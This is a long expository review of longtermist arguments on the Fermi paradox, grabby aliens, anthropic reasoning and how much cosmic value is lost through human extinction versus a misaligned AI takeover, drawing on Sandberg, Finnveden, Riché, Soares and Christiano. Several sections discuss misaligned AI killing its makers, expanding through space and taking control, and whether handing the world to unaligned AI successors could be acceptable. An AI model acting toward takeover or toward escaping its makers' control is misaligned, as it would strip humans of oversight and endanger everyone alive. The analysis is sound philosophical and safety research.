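The grabby aliens model rests on the assumption that expanding civilisations are common enough to meet. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that nobody knows enough to assume this. The Fermi paradox is the apparent conflict between the huge number of stars and the absence of any sign of aliens. People usually arrive at it by multiplying best guesses for factors such as the share of planets with life and the share of those where intelligence evolves.

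Sandberg and colleagues illustrate the mistake with nine unknown factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. If all nine are set to the midpoint, 0.1, their product gives a one-in-a-billion chance of a civilisation at any given star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it is empty is practically zero. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range and the calculation is repeated many times, the galaxy is empty in 21 per cent of cases, because a few low draws are enough to make the product tiny. The average number of civilisations is the same in both calculations, but it is a poor guide to how often there are none.

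They then did the same with estimates that researchers had published for the real factors, combining them at random. The median result was 100 detectable civilisations in the Milky Way, but 30 per cent of the results implied that humans are probably alone in the galaxy, and 10 per cent that they are probably alone in the observable universe. The affectable universe is much smaller than the observable one, so the chance that it holds nobody else is higher. The true uncertainty may also be wider than the published estimates suggest, because Sandberg and colleagues think estimates of the rate at which life arises from chemistry could be off by 200 powers of ten. Their calculation covers only civilisations that exist now, but ones that arise later could take galaxies too.

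The timing of evolution on Earth also fits with intelligent life being extremely rare. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) models the dates of several major transitions, starting from assumptions meant to favour no particular answer. It finds that the transitions would typically take longer than Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many powers of ten. This is consistent with the hard-steps formula, because making one step a thousand times harder makes civilisations a thousand times rarer without changing *n*. The formula therefore fits an empty universe as well as a crowded one, and the case for neighbours depends on the claim that humans are early. If no other civilisation ever arrives, there must be another reason why humans are early, such as small stars being unsuitable for life.

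Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. They accept that the usual candidates look convincing, since each seems to have happened only once and the gaps between them are fairly regular, averaging 0.84 billion years. But they propose that the timing depended on Earth's environment. If the early planet couldn't support complex cells or animals, these could evolve only after it changed, and could then have appeared without much luck. Humans would have evolved late because the period in which Earth suits them began late. They call this a testable alternative and don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model.

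If they are right, the implications for how near other civilisations may be are mixed. The formula can allow for a fixed delay, which only shortens the time left for the hard steps. If there are no hard steps, though, long-lived stars would lose most of their advantage and humans would no longer look especially early, which would remove the main reason for believing in a deadline. But civilisations would also be more common, making it harder to explain why none has reached Earth.

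### Reasoning from one's own existence

Part of the disagreement is about what to infer from the fact that humans exist, rather than about biology. Two rules for doing this give very different answers. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist in some group, called the reference class. Under the self-indication assumption, they should reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers who might have existed, which favours theories in which more observers like them exist.

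Suppose a hotel owner tosses a coin. On heads he puts one sleeping guest in room 1, and on tails he puts a hundred guests in rooms 1 to 100. A guest who knows this wakes up and wonders how the coin fell. On the self-sampling assumption, the odds are even, because someone would wake up either way. On the self-indication assumption, tails is a hundred times as likely as heads, because it puts a hundred times as many guests in the hotel. She then opens her door and sees that she is in room 1. On the self-sampling assumption, heads is now a hundred times as likely as tails, because she would have had only a 1 in 100 chance of being in room 1 if the coin had landed tails. On the self-indication assumption, the odds are now even.

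For civilisations, self-indication favours theories on which many like ours exist, and self-sampling favours theories on which ours is typical. Tristan Cook rebuilt the grabby aliens model and ran it under both rules. He used three sets of starting beliefs about how easily intelligent life evolves, and obtained these probabilities that humans are alone in the observable universe:

| Starting belief | Self-indication | Self-sampling |
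|---|---|---|
| Intelligent life evolves fairly easily | under 0.1% | 64% |
| In between | under 0.1% | 85% |
| Intelligent life rarely evolves | under 0.1% | 92% |

The choice of rule matters far more than the starting beliefs. The self-sampling results also conflict with the argument of Hanson and colleagues, which relies on that rule without naming it but favours neighbours. Cook attributes this to a change of reference class partway through their argument. They estimate the number of hard steps by, in effect, comparing Earth with other planets that stay habitable for about five billion years, but they argue that humans are early by comparing humanity with civilisations on every kind of planet, including those that stay habitable for trillions of years.

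Using either class of planets consistently weakens the argument. Among short-lived planets, many hard steps are plausible, but humans aren't particularly early, because all such planets will stop being habitable within about 50 billion years. Among all planets, the combination of many hard steps and very long habitable lifetimes makes humans look early, but the date at which humans appeared is itself evidence against that combination. After Hanson replied, Cook accepted that there could be other reasons to believe in many hard steps, such as the difficulty of the steps themselves, but he stood by the objection.

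The self-sampling result depends on the possibility that planets around long-lived stars can't support advanced life, which would make humans typical even without aliens. Cook finds that if astronomers established that such planets are habitable, self-sampling would also favour neighbouring civilisations.

Cook prefers to ask how people should bet. Under evidential decision theory, a choice made on Earth matters more if many similar beings elsewhere face the same one. He calculates that a utilitarian who reasons this way and cares about total happiness should act as if other expanding civilisations almost certainly exist, with about 40 in a volume the size of the affectable universe, while one who cares about average happiness should act as if there are probably none within reach.

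### Whether AI explains the silence

If advanced AI usually destroys the civilisations that build it, we might detect no other civilisations even if intelligent life is common. Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, argues that AI develops much faster than the ability to settle other planets. A civilisation therefore develops superintelligence while it still lives on one planet, where it could be wiped out by a war fought with AI weapons, or by a superintelligence that sees its makers as a nuisance and releases a virus. Garrett suggests that technical civilisations typically last only 100 to 200 years. Using optimistic values for how often they arise, he calculates that the Milky Way would hold only one or two at any time, which is consistent with the failure of searches for radio signals.

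This accounts for the lack of radio signals, but not for why we see no expanding civilisations. A misaligned AI that killed its makers and then spread through space would be an expanding civilisation, and under the grabby aliens model's assumptions it would be as visible as any other. Garrett accepts that machine civilisations would be especially well suited to space travel and could spread across the galaxy. He takes the absence of any such civilisation as further evidence that something stops them all early. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) points out that a machine culture's activities should also show up in searches for alien technology.

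So the explanation works only if the AI nearly always dies with its makers or stays at home. Some AIs might stay, for example because their goals are easy to satisfy or concern only the near future, but those that outlive their makers and expand would have to be extraordinarily rare. Sandberg and colleagues make the same point about self-destruction in general, which would do little to resolve the paradox even if it ended 99 per cent of civilisations.

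Garrett's own numbers show how strict the requirement is. His optimistic values imply one new civilisation in the Milky Way every century, or 100 million over ten billion years at a steady rate. If one in a million of these had produced an AI that expanded, there would have been about 100 such AIs. Even slow ships can cross the galaxy in about 100 million years, so any one of these AIs would probably have reached Earth long ago.

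The grabby aliens model leads to a similar conclusion. Hanson and colleagues calculate that we should expect even one other civilisation in the Milky Way today only if more than ten million civilisations never expand for each one that does. This assumes that the non-expanding civilisations last a million years each. If they last only 200 years, the required ratio rises to about 50 billion to one. It seems simpler to suppose that civilisations rarely arise.

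AI takeovers could still affect who humanity's neighbours are. Soares guesses that a third of technologically advanced alien species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. If those AIs expand, our neighbours would be about as close as they would be without the takeovers, but some would be machines pursuing goals their makers did not intend.

All of this assumes that expansion is easy to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions this, arguing that the evidence limits how densely expanding civilisations are spread more than it limits how visible they are. If they alter their surroundings only subtly, the empty sky is no longer evidence that they expand fast. Hanson and colleagues allow for this possibility. Their model would still hold as long as humans could tell if they were living inside a region that such a civilisation had altered.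 Expansion might then be slower than they estimate, and astronomers could look for long, faint arcs across the sky at the borders between altered and untouched space.

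## Who would use the space if humanity did not

If humanity died out, another species on Earth could build a civilisation and expand into the galaxies humanity might have settled, or aliens could settle them. The larger the share of those galaxies' resources they used (the recovered share), and the better they used them, the less value would be lost through extinction.

### A successor on Earth, or aliens

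In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill considers what would happen if humans died out but most other mammals survived. He thinks it more than 50 per cent likely that another species would rebuild civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years before Earth becomes uninhabitable. If none did, he thinks there is around a 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe.

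If both chances are exactly 50 per cent, there is a 25 per cent chance that nobody fills the gap and a 75 per cent chance that somebody does. MacAskill concludes that if the replacements would be as good as humans on average, preventing human extinction might be worth about 75 per cent less than if nobody would replace them.

These are his personal judgements, and he has held different ones. Maxime Riché's *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025) quotes a 2023 comment in which MacAskill called 90 per cent reasonable for each of the two chances. If the two are independent, the chance of the gap staying open is only 1 per cent. Ord replied that he thought humanity was more likely than not to be alone in the affectable universe, which would put the chance of aliens below 50 per cent.

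The chance of a successor species depends on which steps in evolution were hard. If the step from early mammals to humans was easy, there is plenty of time for it to happen again. If it was one of Carter's hard steps, it would normally take far longer than Earth has left, and 50 per cent is much too high an estimate of that chance.

A successor would lose little by being late if there are no aliens. Ord's figure for how fast the affectable universe shrinks implies that a delay of 100 million years would put only about 2 per cent of the reachable galaxies out of reach. If there are aliens, the successor would lose more territory by being late, but the aliens would use what it lost.

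### How much aliens would take

Lukas Finnveden replaced the guess about aliens with a calculation in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (2019). He started from the wide uncertainty that Sandberg and colleagues had described, but chose a more pessimistic middle estimate for the origin of life of once per 10¹⁰⁰ planets. On those assumptions alone, humanity probably has no neighbours. He then accounted for the facts that no aliens have reached the Milky Way and that humans exist.

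He illustrates the method with three possibilities. The observable universe has about 10²² stars. If a civilisation arose once per 10¹⁰ stars, there would be a trillion of them, and at least one would almost certainly have reached us. If one arose per 10²⁰ stars, there would be about a hundred, and it wouldn't be surprising that none had arrived yet. If one arose per 10³⁰ stars, humans would probably be alone.

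The empty sky rules out the trillion civilisations but gives no reason to prefer either of the other two possibilities. The existence of humans does give a reason if one accepts the self-indication assumption, which favours theories on which more observers like us exist. In a large enough universe, a rate of one civilisation per 10²⁰ stars produces ten billion times as many civilisations like ours as a rate of one per 10³⁰. So someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now be almost certain of the higher one. The same reasoning always leads to roughly the most crowded universe that the empty sky allows.

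In the full calculation, Finnveden counted about 17 million billion planets from which a civilisation could have reached the Milky Way by now. He then simulated civilisations spreading at 80 per cent of light speed, from the Big Bang until about 60 billion years after it. Averaged over the possible densities of civilisations, probes from Earth were the first to reach 5 per cent of the space within their range. If Earth had sent none, other civilisations would eventually have taken 64 per cent of the space its probes reached first, and 36 per cent would have stayed empty.

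At the median density, other civilisations would have used almost all of Earth's share of space if humanity had not, but that share was only 0.5 per cent of the space within range. The 36 per cent that would have stayed empty comes from less crowded scenarios, which are less likely but count heavily in the average because Earth gets far more space in them.

The result is fairly robust. If probes travel faster, each civilisation reaches more space, but civilisations are then likely to be rarer, since none has reached us. These two effects roughly cancel. When Finnveden varied the speed of travel and the dates at which planets and civilisations form, the recovered share stayed between 49 and 81 per cent. In a comment on his own work, he said he believed the share was between 30 and 95 per cent. These estimates assume that travel between galaxies is possible.

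### Why the answer depends on decision theory

Riché used results from Finnveden and from Cook's version of the grabby aliens model to test the claim that most of humanity's potential resources will be taken whether or not humanity expands. Finnveden's results imply that other civilisations would take 64 per cent of those resources if humanity did not, which Riché treats as the conservative estimate. Cook's results give 84 per cent, which is Riché's best guess and the figure he uses in *The convergent path to the stars*. He got it by measuring areas on one of Cook's graphs, so the second digit is unreliable.

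Both figures assume that people should count the choices of their exact copies. An infinite or large enough universe may contain beings who are physically identical to us and make the same decisions, but are too far away for any signal from Earth to ever reach them. Evidential decision theory takes these matching decisions into account, while causal decision theory does not.

The claim mostly fails without the copies. Using purely causal reasoning, Riché puts the recovered share at 1 per cent at most with Finnveden's starting beliefs and 50 per cent at most with Cook's.

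Suppose humanity is equally likely to be alone, with 20 billion galaxies to itself, or to have neighbours and only 100,000 galaxies. If humanity were gone, the neighbours would take all 100,000. On average, humanity can expect about 10 billion galaxies, of which others would take 50,000, or 0.0005 per cent, in its absence. A causal reasoner should therefore plan almost entirely for the empty universe, because it accounts for nearly all the galaxies at stake.

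An evidential reasoner adds up the galaxies at stake for all her copies. Civilisations are 200,000 times as dense in the crowded universe, so it holds 200,000 times as many copies of her, but each decides the fate of about 100,000 galaxies instead of 20 billion. These differences cancel, so both possibilities matter equally and the recovered share rises to 50 per cent, although the evidence about aliens has not changed.

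Anyone who rejects evidential reasoning or doubts that the copies exist can therefore ignore most of the 84 per cent. Riché accepts that the copies probably don't exist if the universe is finite and its starting conditions could vary continuously. He suggests that people who are undecided between the two theories should still act on the evidential one, because the number of copies makes the stakes so much larger, but he admits that this argument isn't fully rigorous. It also means that a theory can decide the matter because its stakes are so large, even for someone who thinks it improbable. The same feature made some of Tarsney's conclusions hard to accept.

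People's choices may be evidence about more than what their exact copies do. Riché expects this wider correlation to raise the recovered share, since crowded universes would count for even more. But it could also lower the share, because if humanity's carelessness with engineered viruses is a sign that its neighbours are careless too, fewer of them will survive to take over the galaxies humanity would have used.

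The chance of a successor species on Earth doesn't depend on any of this. If MacAskill is right that it is at least 50 per cent, even a causal reasoner in an empty universe should expect others to recover about half of the space. Adding the same chance to Riché's best guess would raise the recovered share from 84 to 92 per cent.

Resources may also decay before anyone else reaches them. Based on Cook's simulations, Riché thinks aliens might reach some galaxies as much as 40 billion years later than humans would have, after stars like the Sun have burned out. He guesses that this delay would reduce the recovered resources by about 6 per cent, lowering the share recovered from 84 to 79 per cent. The reduction is this small because he assumes an even chance that the main resource is dark energy, dark matter or thin gas, which would barely decay, though nobody knows how to use the first two.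 If only starlight is usable and no successor appears on Earth, Riché's figures imply a loss of about 20 per cent, which lowers the share to 67 per cent.

### Whether others would use it as well

A high recovered share is good news only if other civilisations use the space they recover for something worthwhile. *Alien counterfactuals* makes this point and, lacking evidence to the contrary, assumes that human civilisation is about average.

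Riché has a longer argument for the same assumption. A species has to win a series of contests before it can shape a civilisation that spreads through space, and he thinks these contests leave a narrow range of winners. The life forms that expand first are probably built from carbon and water, on planets that stay habitable for billions of years. Their dominant species are likely to be social, learn from one another and pass on culture. Within those species, power goes to societies that favour science and trade, and finally to the few individuals who direct the most advanced AI. Since nobody can predict what any such civilisation would do over billions of years, Riché argues that we would need strong evidence that humans are unusual before expecting them to do better or worse than the rest.

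Finnveden's reasoning gives this some support. If our existence is evidence that life is common, it is mostly evidence for life that arises roughly as ours did, so the neighbouring civilisations it leads us to expect should have histories like ours.

But these contests select for the ability to reach the stars, and civilisations with that ability may still have opposite aims. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, think that settlement by humanity's replacements may well be worse than human settlement. One of their reasons is that what people would want on reflection probably depends partly on human brains and culture.

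Riché guesses that other civilisations would create 95 to 99 per cent as much value per unit of resource as humanity would. He calls this speculative, and his 80 per cent confidence interval runs from a quarter as much to twice as much. He acknowledges that *The convergent path to the stars* leaves out the arguments against this similarity.

One commenter objected that people can steer humanity's future but not an alien one. Riché answered that he was comparing the average values of the two, and that steering is a separate matter. The reply is fair, and it supports his practical conclusion that, if the averages are similar, people can do the most for the cosmic future by making their own civilisation better than average.

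### Extinction and takeover compared

An extinct humanity leaves its region open, but an expanding misaligned AI occupies the region and would presumably defend it.

Let *h*, *a* and *m* now be the value per unit of resource under humans, aliens and a misaligned AI, and let *q* be the recovered share. In these letters, the earlier accounting puts the loss from extinction at *h* − *qa* and the loss from takeover at *h* − *m*. With *h* set to 1 and *q* to Riché's 0.84, the losses are:

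| Value under aliens (*a*) | Value under the AI (*m*) | Loss from extinction | Loss from takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.5 |

If aliens are as good as humans and the AI's goals are worthless, a takeover is more than six times as bad as extinction. Someone who cared only about the total value in the cosmos should then prefer cutting takeover risk by one percentage point to cutting extinction risk by six. Work to prevent pandemics and nuclear war would lose most of its importance for the distant future, though it would still protect everyone alive today.

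If aliens are only half as good, the ratio falls to about 1.7. Alignment still comes first, but a project that reduced extinction risk at half the cost would be the better choice.

An AI whose goals were worth half as much as humanity's would reduce the loss from a takeover to 0.5. That is still three times the loss from extinction if aliens are as good as humans, but slightly less than it if they are half as good. Takeover is the larger loss when *m* is below *qa*, which is 0.42 if aliens are half as good as humans.

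In an earlier Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Alien colonization of Earth's impact on the relative importance of reducing different existential risks*, one commenter reached a similar result from Finnveden's rounded estimate that aliens would use 70 per cent of the space if humanity did not. The commenter calculated that, if aliens are as good as humans, preventing a takeover by a worthless AI is about three times as good as preventing extinction. They noted that this assumes whoever takes territory first can keep it.

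Aliens could also do more harm than good. Finnveden considers the case where they would do as much harm as humans would do good. He estimates that aliens would take about 64% of the space humans left unused, so human extinction would be 1.64 times as bad as losing only the good humans would have done. Some people expect human settlement to do more harm than good too, for instance because they give most weight to suffering. On these figures, they should still want humans to expand if aliens would do more than about one and a half times as much harm as humans in the same space.

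The losses in the table apply only if a humanity saved from extinction goes on to use its galaxies well, but it might lose control to an AI a few years later. If the chance of that is 0.5 and the AI's goals are worthless, survival is worth only 0.5 on average. If aliens run the same risk with their own AIs, so that *a* is also 0.5, others would recover 0.42 and preventing extinction would gain just 0.08, while preventing a takeover would still gain 1.

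If aliens nearly always kept control of their AIs, others would recover 0.84, which is more than the 0.5 humanity could expect. Extinction would then be the better outcome if judged by the cosmic total alone. Few people would accept that conclusion, and many would take it as a reason not to judge by the total alone.

The case for making takeover a higher priority than extinction needs some positive reason to expect more from aliens than from a misaligned AI. Ignorance can't provide one, because if people should assume that aliens are as good as humans on the grounds that nobody can predict what either would do, the same could be said of a misaligned AI. With *a* and *m* both at 1, takeover loses nothing and extinction loses 0.16. MacAskill similarly argues that anyone who thinks it hopeless to predict which civilisations would be better has no grounds for calling an AI takeover bad in the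 long run.

Not every disaster caused by AI would close the region to other civilisations, either. One participant in the forum discussion doubted that anyone could be more than 90 per cent confident about any feature of the world after such a disaster. An AI might kill everyone and then fail, or never leave the solar system. If there is an even chance that it expands, the expected loss in the first row of the table falls from 1 to 0.58.

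This suggests a fallback for people who expect alignment to fail. In the introduction to his work, Riché proposes giving early AI systems an active preference against settling space, which their makers could remove later if the systems proved to accept correction. A misaligned AI that kept this preference would leave the galaxies to others, and the loss would be the same as from extinction. On the table's figures, this would save between 0.42 and 0.84 compared with a takeover by a worthless AI that expanded. It would save nothing if no one else ever came. The proposal also requires developers to instil one lasting preference in a system they had otherwise failed to align.

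## How good the future would be under humans, aliens or a misaligned AI

The comparison of extinction with takeover used invented values for how well aliens or a misaligned AI would use the galaxies. Nobody can measure those values, and many people skip the question. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) describes a prevailing approach to improving the future that treats both extinction and misaligned AI takeover as worth roughly nothing. Soares thinks this is about right for a misaligned AI but too pessimistic about aliens. Others argue that a misaligned AI might do as well as humans, or that humans might do more harm than a machine that felt nothing.

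### Soares's estimates

In the 2022 essay where he estimated the distance to the nearest aliens, Soares also asked who would make the best use of humanity's region of space. He compared four controllers: humans with an aligned superintelligence, humans who never build a superintelligence, a random alien species with its own aligned superintelligence, and a misaligned AI built by humans. "Aligned" here means that humans have solved every problem in aiming the AI at what they would ideally want, which makes a superb outcome nearly true by definition. For the other three controllers, Soares's odds convert to these percentages, rounded:

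| Outcome | What it means | Aliens with superintelligence | Misaligned AI | Humans without superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the possible value | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Weak utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the region with glorious human civilisations | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| Pretty good | At least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 43 | 0 | 21 |
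| Conscious "meh" | Worse than that but no worse than an empty region, with much conscious experience | 22 | 10 | 15 |
| Unconscious "meh" | The same, with little or no conscious experience | 27 | 90 | 42 |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty region | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Soares calls these numbers rough, unstable and off-the-cuff. He has no model behind them and expects he would find some inconsistent if he thought longer. He published them because they are more informative about his view than words like "unlikely".

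The last column mixes three outcomes, because Soares thinks that humans without superintelligence would probably lose their region to someone who had it. He gives aliens a 50 per cent chance of taking it and a misaligned AI built by aliens 30 per cent, which leaves humans a 20 per cent chance of keeping it. Of the column's 18 percentage points of utopia, only about one comes from the aliens and none from the alien-built AI, so about 17 must come from the 20 per cent of cases in which humans stay in charge. This implies that humans without superintelligence would have roughly an 85 per cent chance of reaching a utopia if nobody interfered.

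Soares acknowledges that this is an optimistic view of human nature. He holds it on the condition that dissatisfied groups can always leave and try a new way of living elsewhere. Without that freedom, he sees a large chance that humanity would get stuck in a bad state and never make good use of the stars.

The classes are also so wide that the percentages alone don't show how much better one controller is than another. A "pretty good" outcome fills galaxies with happy lives, yet it might be half or a hundredth as good as the best possible future. An invented scoring shows how much this matters. It gives both "meh" classes 0 and a weak dystopia the negative of the score for a "pretty good" outcome.

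| Scores for strong utopia, weak utopia and pretty good | Aliens with superintelligence | Humans without superintelligence | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 75, 50 | 21 | 23 | 0 |
| 100, 10, 1 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 0 |

Soares's remarks fit the second row better. He suspects that aliens would create orders of magnitude less value in the region than humans would, even humans without superintelligence. But two thirds of the aliens' score in that row comes from their 1 per cent chance of a strong utopia, an off-the-cuff estimate that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

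Either row changes the earlier comparison of extinction with takeover, which made takeover look more than six times as bad only because it assumed that aliens would do as well as humans. If other civilisations would recover 84 per cent of the resources, as Riché estimates, extinction would lose 83 per cent of the best future on the first scoring and 99 per cent on the second. A takeover would lose all of it. If Soares is right about aliens, the two losses are nearly equal, and preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone matters almost as much for the distant future as preventing a takeover.

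### Evolved minds and trained minds

Soares expects more from aliens than from a misaligned AI because he thinks evolution would have shaped aliens somewhat as it shaped humans. He traces the human habit of caring about strangers to three conditions. Early humans needed help from people outside their families. They weren't clever enough to calculate whether each favour would benefit them, so a general inclination to be kind served them well. And they became a technological species before natural selection had time to narrow that inclination. He doesn't know how often all three conditions occur together, but some other social species may have met them.

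AI developers, by contrast, pick tasks that seem to require intelligence and adjust the system until it does well on them. Soares expects the system's goals to be by-products of those tasks, just as a taste for sugar is a by-product of evolution's pressure to reproduce. Since the pressures differ, the by-products should differ too. His standard example is an AI that fills the galaxies with microscopic squiggles of matter because that pattern happens to satisfy the goals its training produced.

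Most people who worry about misaligned AI accept the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind can combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal. On this view, even a superintelligence that understood perfectly why humans dislike squiggles would need some reason of its own to care. Critics of the thesis suggest that high intelligence may bring moral understanding, which may in turn bring the motivation to act on it. If they are right, a misaligned superintelligence would be less bad than Soares thinks, though it might also reach moral conclusions that humans wouldn't welcome.

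Developers could try to imitate evolution by putting many AIs together and rewarding the ones that multiply. Soares thinks this would achieve almost nothing, because the AIs would still differ from animals in their basic design and the artificial environment would differ from a natural one in ways nobody had noticed. He thinks the most successful AIs would still kill their developers.

He is less confident about aliens than about AI. He thinks aliens might share almost nothing with humans, and concedes that his whole case for preferring them to an AI could easily be wrong. There is only one example of a technological species to generalise from.

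### Whether anyone would be there to enjoy it

Soares also thinks consciousness is an accident of human evolution and that powerful minds could do without it. To support this, he imagines a time machine that produces a random series of actions and then checks whether the world is full of paperclips. If not, it resets time and tries another series. The machine never plans, learns or thinks, yet anyone living in the history it keeps would see factories spread from star to star and every attempt to stop them fail. Steering the world towards an exact and unlikely result therefore doesn't require consciousness.

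Nobody can build such a machine, and the example shows only that unconscious optimisation is possible in principle. Real AIs have to reason, and reasoning may bring consciousness with it. Soares replies with an analogy. If people silently told themselves "I sneezed" every time they sneezed, and this remark was what mattered morally, a dog's sneeze would be poor evidence that dogs make the remark too, because dogs and humans sneeze for reasons that have nothing to do with it. Similarly, an AI might plan, learn and avoid damage without the further inner process that makes those things feel like something to a human. People readily see minds in stick figures, so Soares distrusts the impression that a capable system must have an inner life.

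He says he has a partial theory of what this further process is, but the essay doesn't set it out, so readers can't check the step on which his estimates depend. He estimates a 90 per cent chance that, if someone produced hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs, fewer than 1 per cent of them would be conscious. He gives odds of 1 to 2 or 1 to 3 that many advanced alien species are conscious, and a one in four chance that his thinking on the matter contains a huge mistake.

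Soares guesses that the most common aliens would have minds and cultures people could come to regard as kindred, but would feel nothing. Yet his table puts only 27 per cent of alien futures in the unconscious "meh" class, so a good part of the 43 per cent he rates "pretty good" must have few or no conscious inhabitants. He accepts this, and thinks people might decide, on reflection, that evolved creatures with a long history and a strange culture are worth having in the universe even if none of them has experiences.

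Many people would disagree. A utilitarian who counts only experience would value such a civilisation and the squiggles equally. For her, how much better aliens are than a misaligned AI depends almost entirely on how often each is conscious and how pleasant its experiences are. If Soares is mistaken and nearly every sophisticated mind is conscious, much of his case against AI fails, though conscious AIs might still have miserable lives or leave most of their galaxies without minds.

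### A human standard for judging aliens

Soares judges the future by cosmopolitan value, a broad concern for all kinds of minds, including ones whose ways at first seem strange or repellent. He hopes that humans will meet or create minds that change human ideas of what is good, and he isn't asking for the tastes of people alive in 2022 to be preserved.

Soares argues that a cosmopolitan can welcome strange minds and still rank human values above theirs, because cosmopolitanism doesn't require being indifferent between values or averaging everyone's. He describes a species of intelligent ants who would gladly kill humans and lay eggs in their corpses. They are about to wipe out the Fuzzies, a gentler species that hasn't yet learned to defend itself. A cosmopolitan cares about both species and tries to protect the Fuzzies, whether or not either species would do the same for her. Averaging the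 two species' wishes would instead let part of the slaughter go ahead.

Soares says that cosmopolitan value is itself a human value, because ants don't share it. Humans can hold it without favouring their own species, but another species may not have it.

Soares also thinks cosmopolitan value is easily lost. Concern for all minds has many separate requirements. For example, the future should contain variety as well as pleasure, and its inhabitants should have some say in their own lives. A controller that met most of these requirements but missed one might produce something of little worth, such as a galaxy of identical blissful minds. If the list of requirements is long, a species that evolved separately is unlikely to have arrived at the same list by chance. Soares therefore expects a large loss whenever control passes from one species to another, even if both mean well.

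He illustrates the choice by asking whether it would be better for an ant-queen's will to shape the whole region efficiently or for unaided humans to fill a little of it with clumsily made fun. He would choose the fun, though without much confidence.

How much weight this ranking deserves depends on whose values set the standard. One reader complained that Soares had combined two questions, what is valuable and who would produce it, so that people who disagreed couldn't tell which one divided them. An ant-queen who drew up the same table by her own values would presumably put ants at the top. Soares agrees that no standard exists apart from the ones minds hold, and says that people have no choice but to use theirs. That is a fair answer for a human deciding what to do, but it also means that part of the human lead in his table comes from judging by human values rather than from anything he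 has learned about aliens.

### When shared values make things worse

Soares recommends *Three Worlds Collide*, a story by Yudkowsky, as a picture of how different aliens might be. A human ship meets two other species at the same star. The Babyeaters are honourable and cooperative, have a literature, and love their young. They also eat most of their children, who are conscious and die in pain, and they regard this as the foundation of morality. The Superhappies feel almost nothing but pleasure and have great sympathy for others. They are horrified by both the Babyeaters and the humans, and propose to stop the eating and to remove pain from human life.

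The Babyeaters have far more in common with humans than a squiggle-making AI does. They care about loyalty and children, and they suffer, so their galaxies could contain more horror than the AI's, where there would be nobody to hurt. Soares accepts that, in general, overlapping values make outcomes more extreme in both directions. A controller that cares about the same things as humans is more likely both to increase them enormously and to do the opposite, so conscious aliens would probably produce the worst futures as well as the best.

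In his table, this appears as a 5 per cent chance of a weak dystopia under aliens, against almost none under a misaligned AI. He still prefers aliens. He gives them a 45 per cent chance of producing a "pretty good" outcome or better, so a dystopia would have to be at least nine times as bad as a "pretty good" outcome is good before the aliens' average fell below zero. Some people think severe suffering outweighs happiness by that much, and they should prefer the AI if they accept the rest of the table.

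The Superhappies' future is harder to rate. Many readers would think that people who couldn't feel pain or grief had lost something, and might rate such a future well below a human utopia. Someone whose main concern is suffering could rate it above anything humans would build, even if they agreed with those readers about every fact in the story.

### Christiano and the question of good successors

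Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2018 that people had neglected the question of which unaligned AIs would be worth having. He thought a future full of AI could be good either because the AIs do what humans want, or because they flourish on their own terms, with different preferences, and humans might have reason to be glad for them. He spent most of his time on alignment but thought the second possibility was a plausible fallback.

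He counts an AI as a "good successor" only if handing it control of the world would be better than a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. If extinction is worth nothing, the successor must achieve more than 90 per cent of the value an aligned AI would. If other civilisations would recover 84 per cent of that value after an extinction, the gamble is worth more, and the threshold rises to more than 98 per cent.

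Christiano didn't share the common feeling that people should be happy for their AI descendants whatever those descendants turn out to want. He thought this feeling came from comparing AIs to children, and that corporations were as good a comparison. He wrote that it is just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the galaxies and maximising some strange equivalent of profit as to imagine automated children filling them with some strange equivalent of art. The AI's goals would matter more than whether it has experiences. If those goals happen to involve conscious minds, he would expect little value to result, because nobody is trying to make those minds' lives good.

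To show that a good unaligned successor was at least possible, he described a plan that he called implausible. Developers would simulate the Earth, rerun evolution until it produced a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, then show its members the real world and hand it over. The members of this civilisation would already be running on computers, perhaps a thousand times faster than biological humans, so ecological disasters couldn't harm them and they wouldn't be so much slower than any AI they built.

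Christiano had two reasons for thinking that handing control to a simulated civilisation might be good. People might simply value such a civilisation. They might also reason that other civilisations in their position face the same choice. If each hands control to creatures that would have done the same for it, a civilisation that fails at alignment might have its values carried on elsewhere. Critics said it would be hard to check whether the simulated creatures would really reciprocate. The creatures might be running their own simulations to decide whom to trust, and a complete simulation of them would have to include those. A computer can only fully simulate civilisations that use less computing than it has, so control would pass to civilisations that use less and less computing unless somebody found a way to judge them from incomplete evidence. Christiano thought that repeated experiments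 on the simulated society, with help from some of its members, would probably be enough.

When pressed for a number, he guessed that AIs flourishing on their own terms would recover 25 per cent of the value lost by failing at alignment. He added that further thought could move his estimate to zero or above 90 per cent. If humans and aliens both score 1, then under his guess a takeover loses 0.75 rather than 1, which is still far more than the 0.16 lost through extinction. At 90 per cent, a takeover would lose only 0.1, less than extinction, so his range leaves open which disaster is worse.

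Soares's objection to evolution-like training also applies to this plan. He doubts that people could recreate the conditions that made humans kind, since they don't know which ones mattered. Christiano's simulated creatures would at least have evolved under conditions close to Earth's, but nobody is building AI this way.

### Barnett's case for unaligned AI

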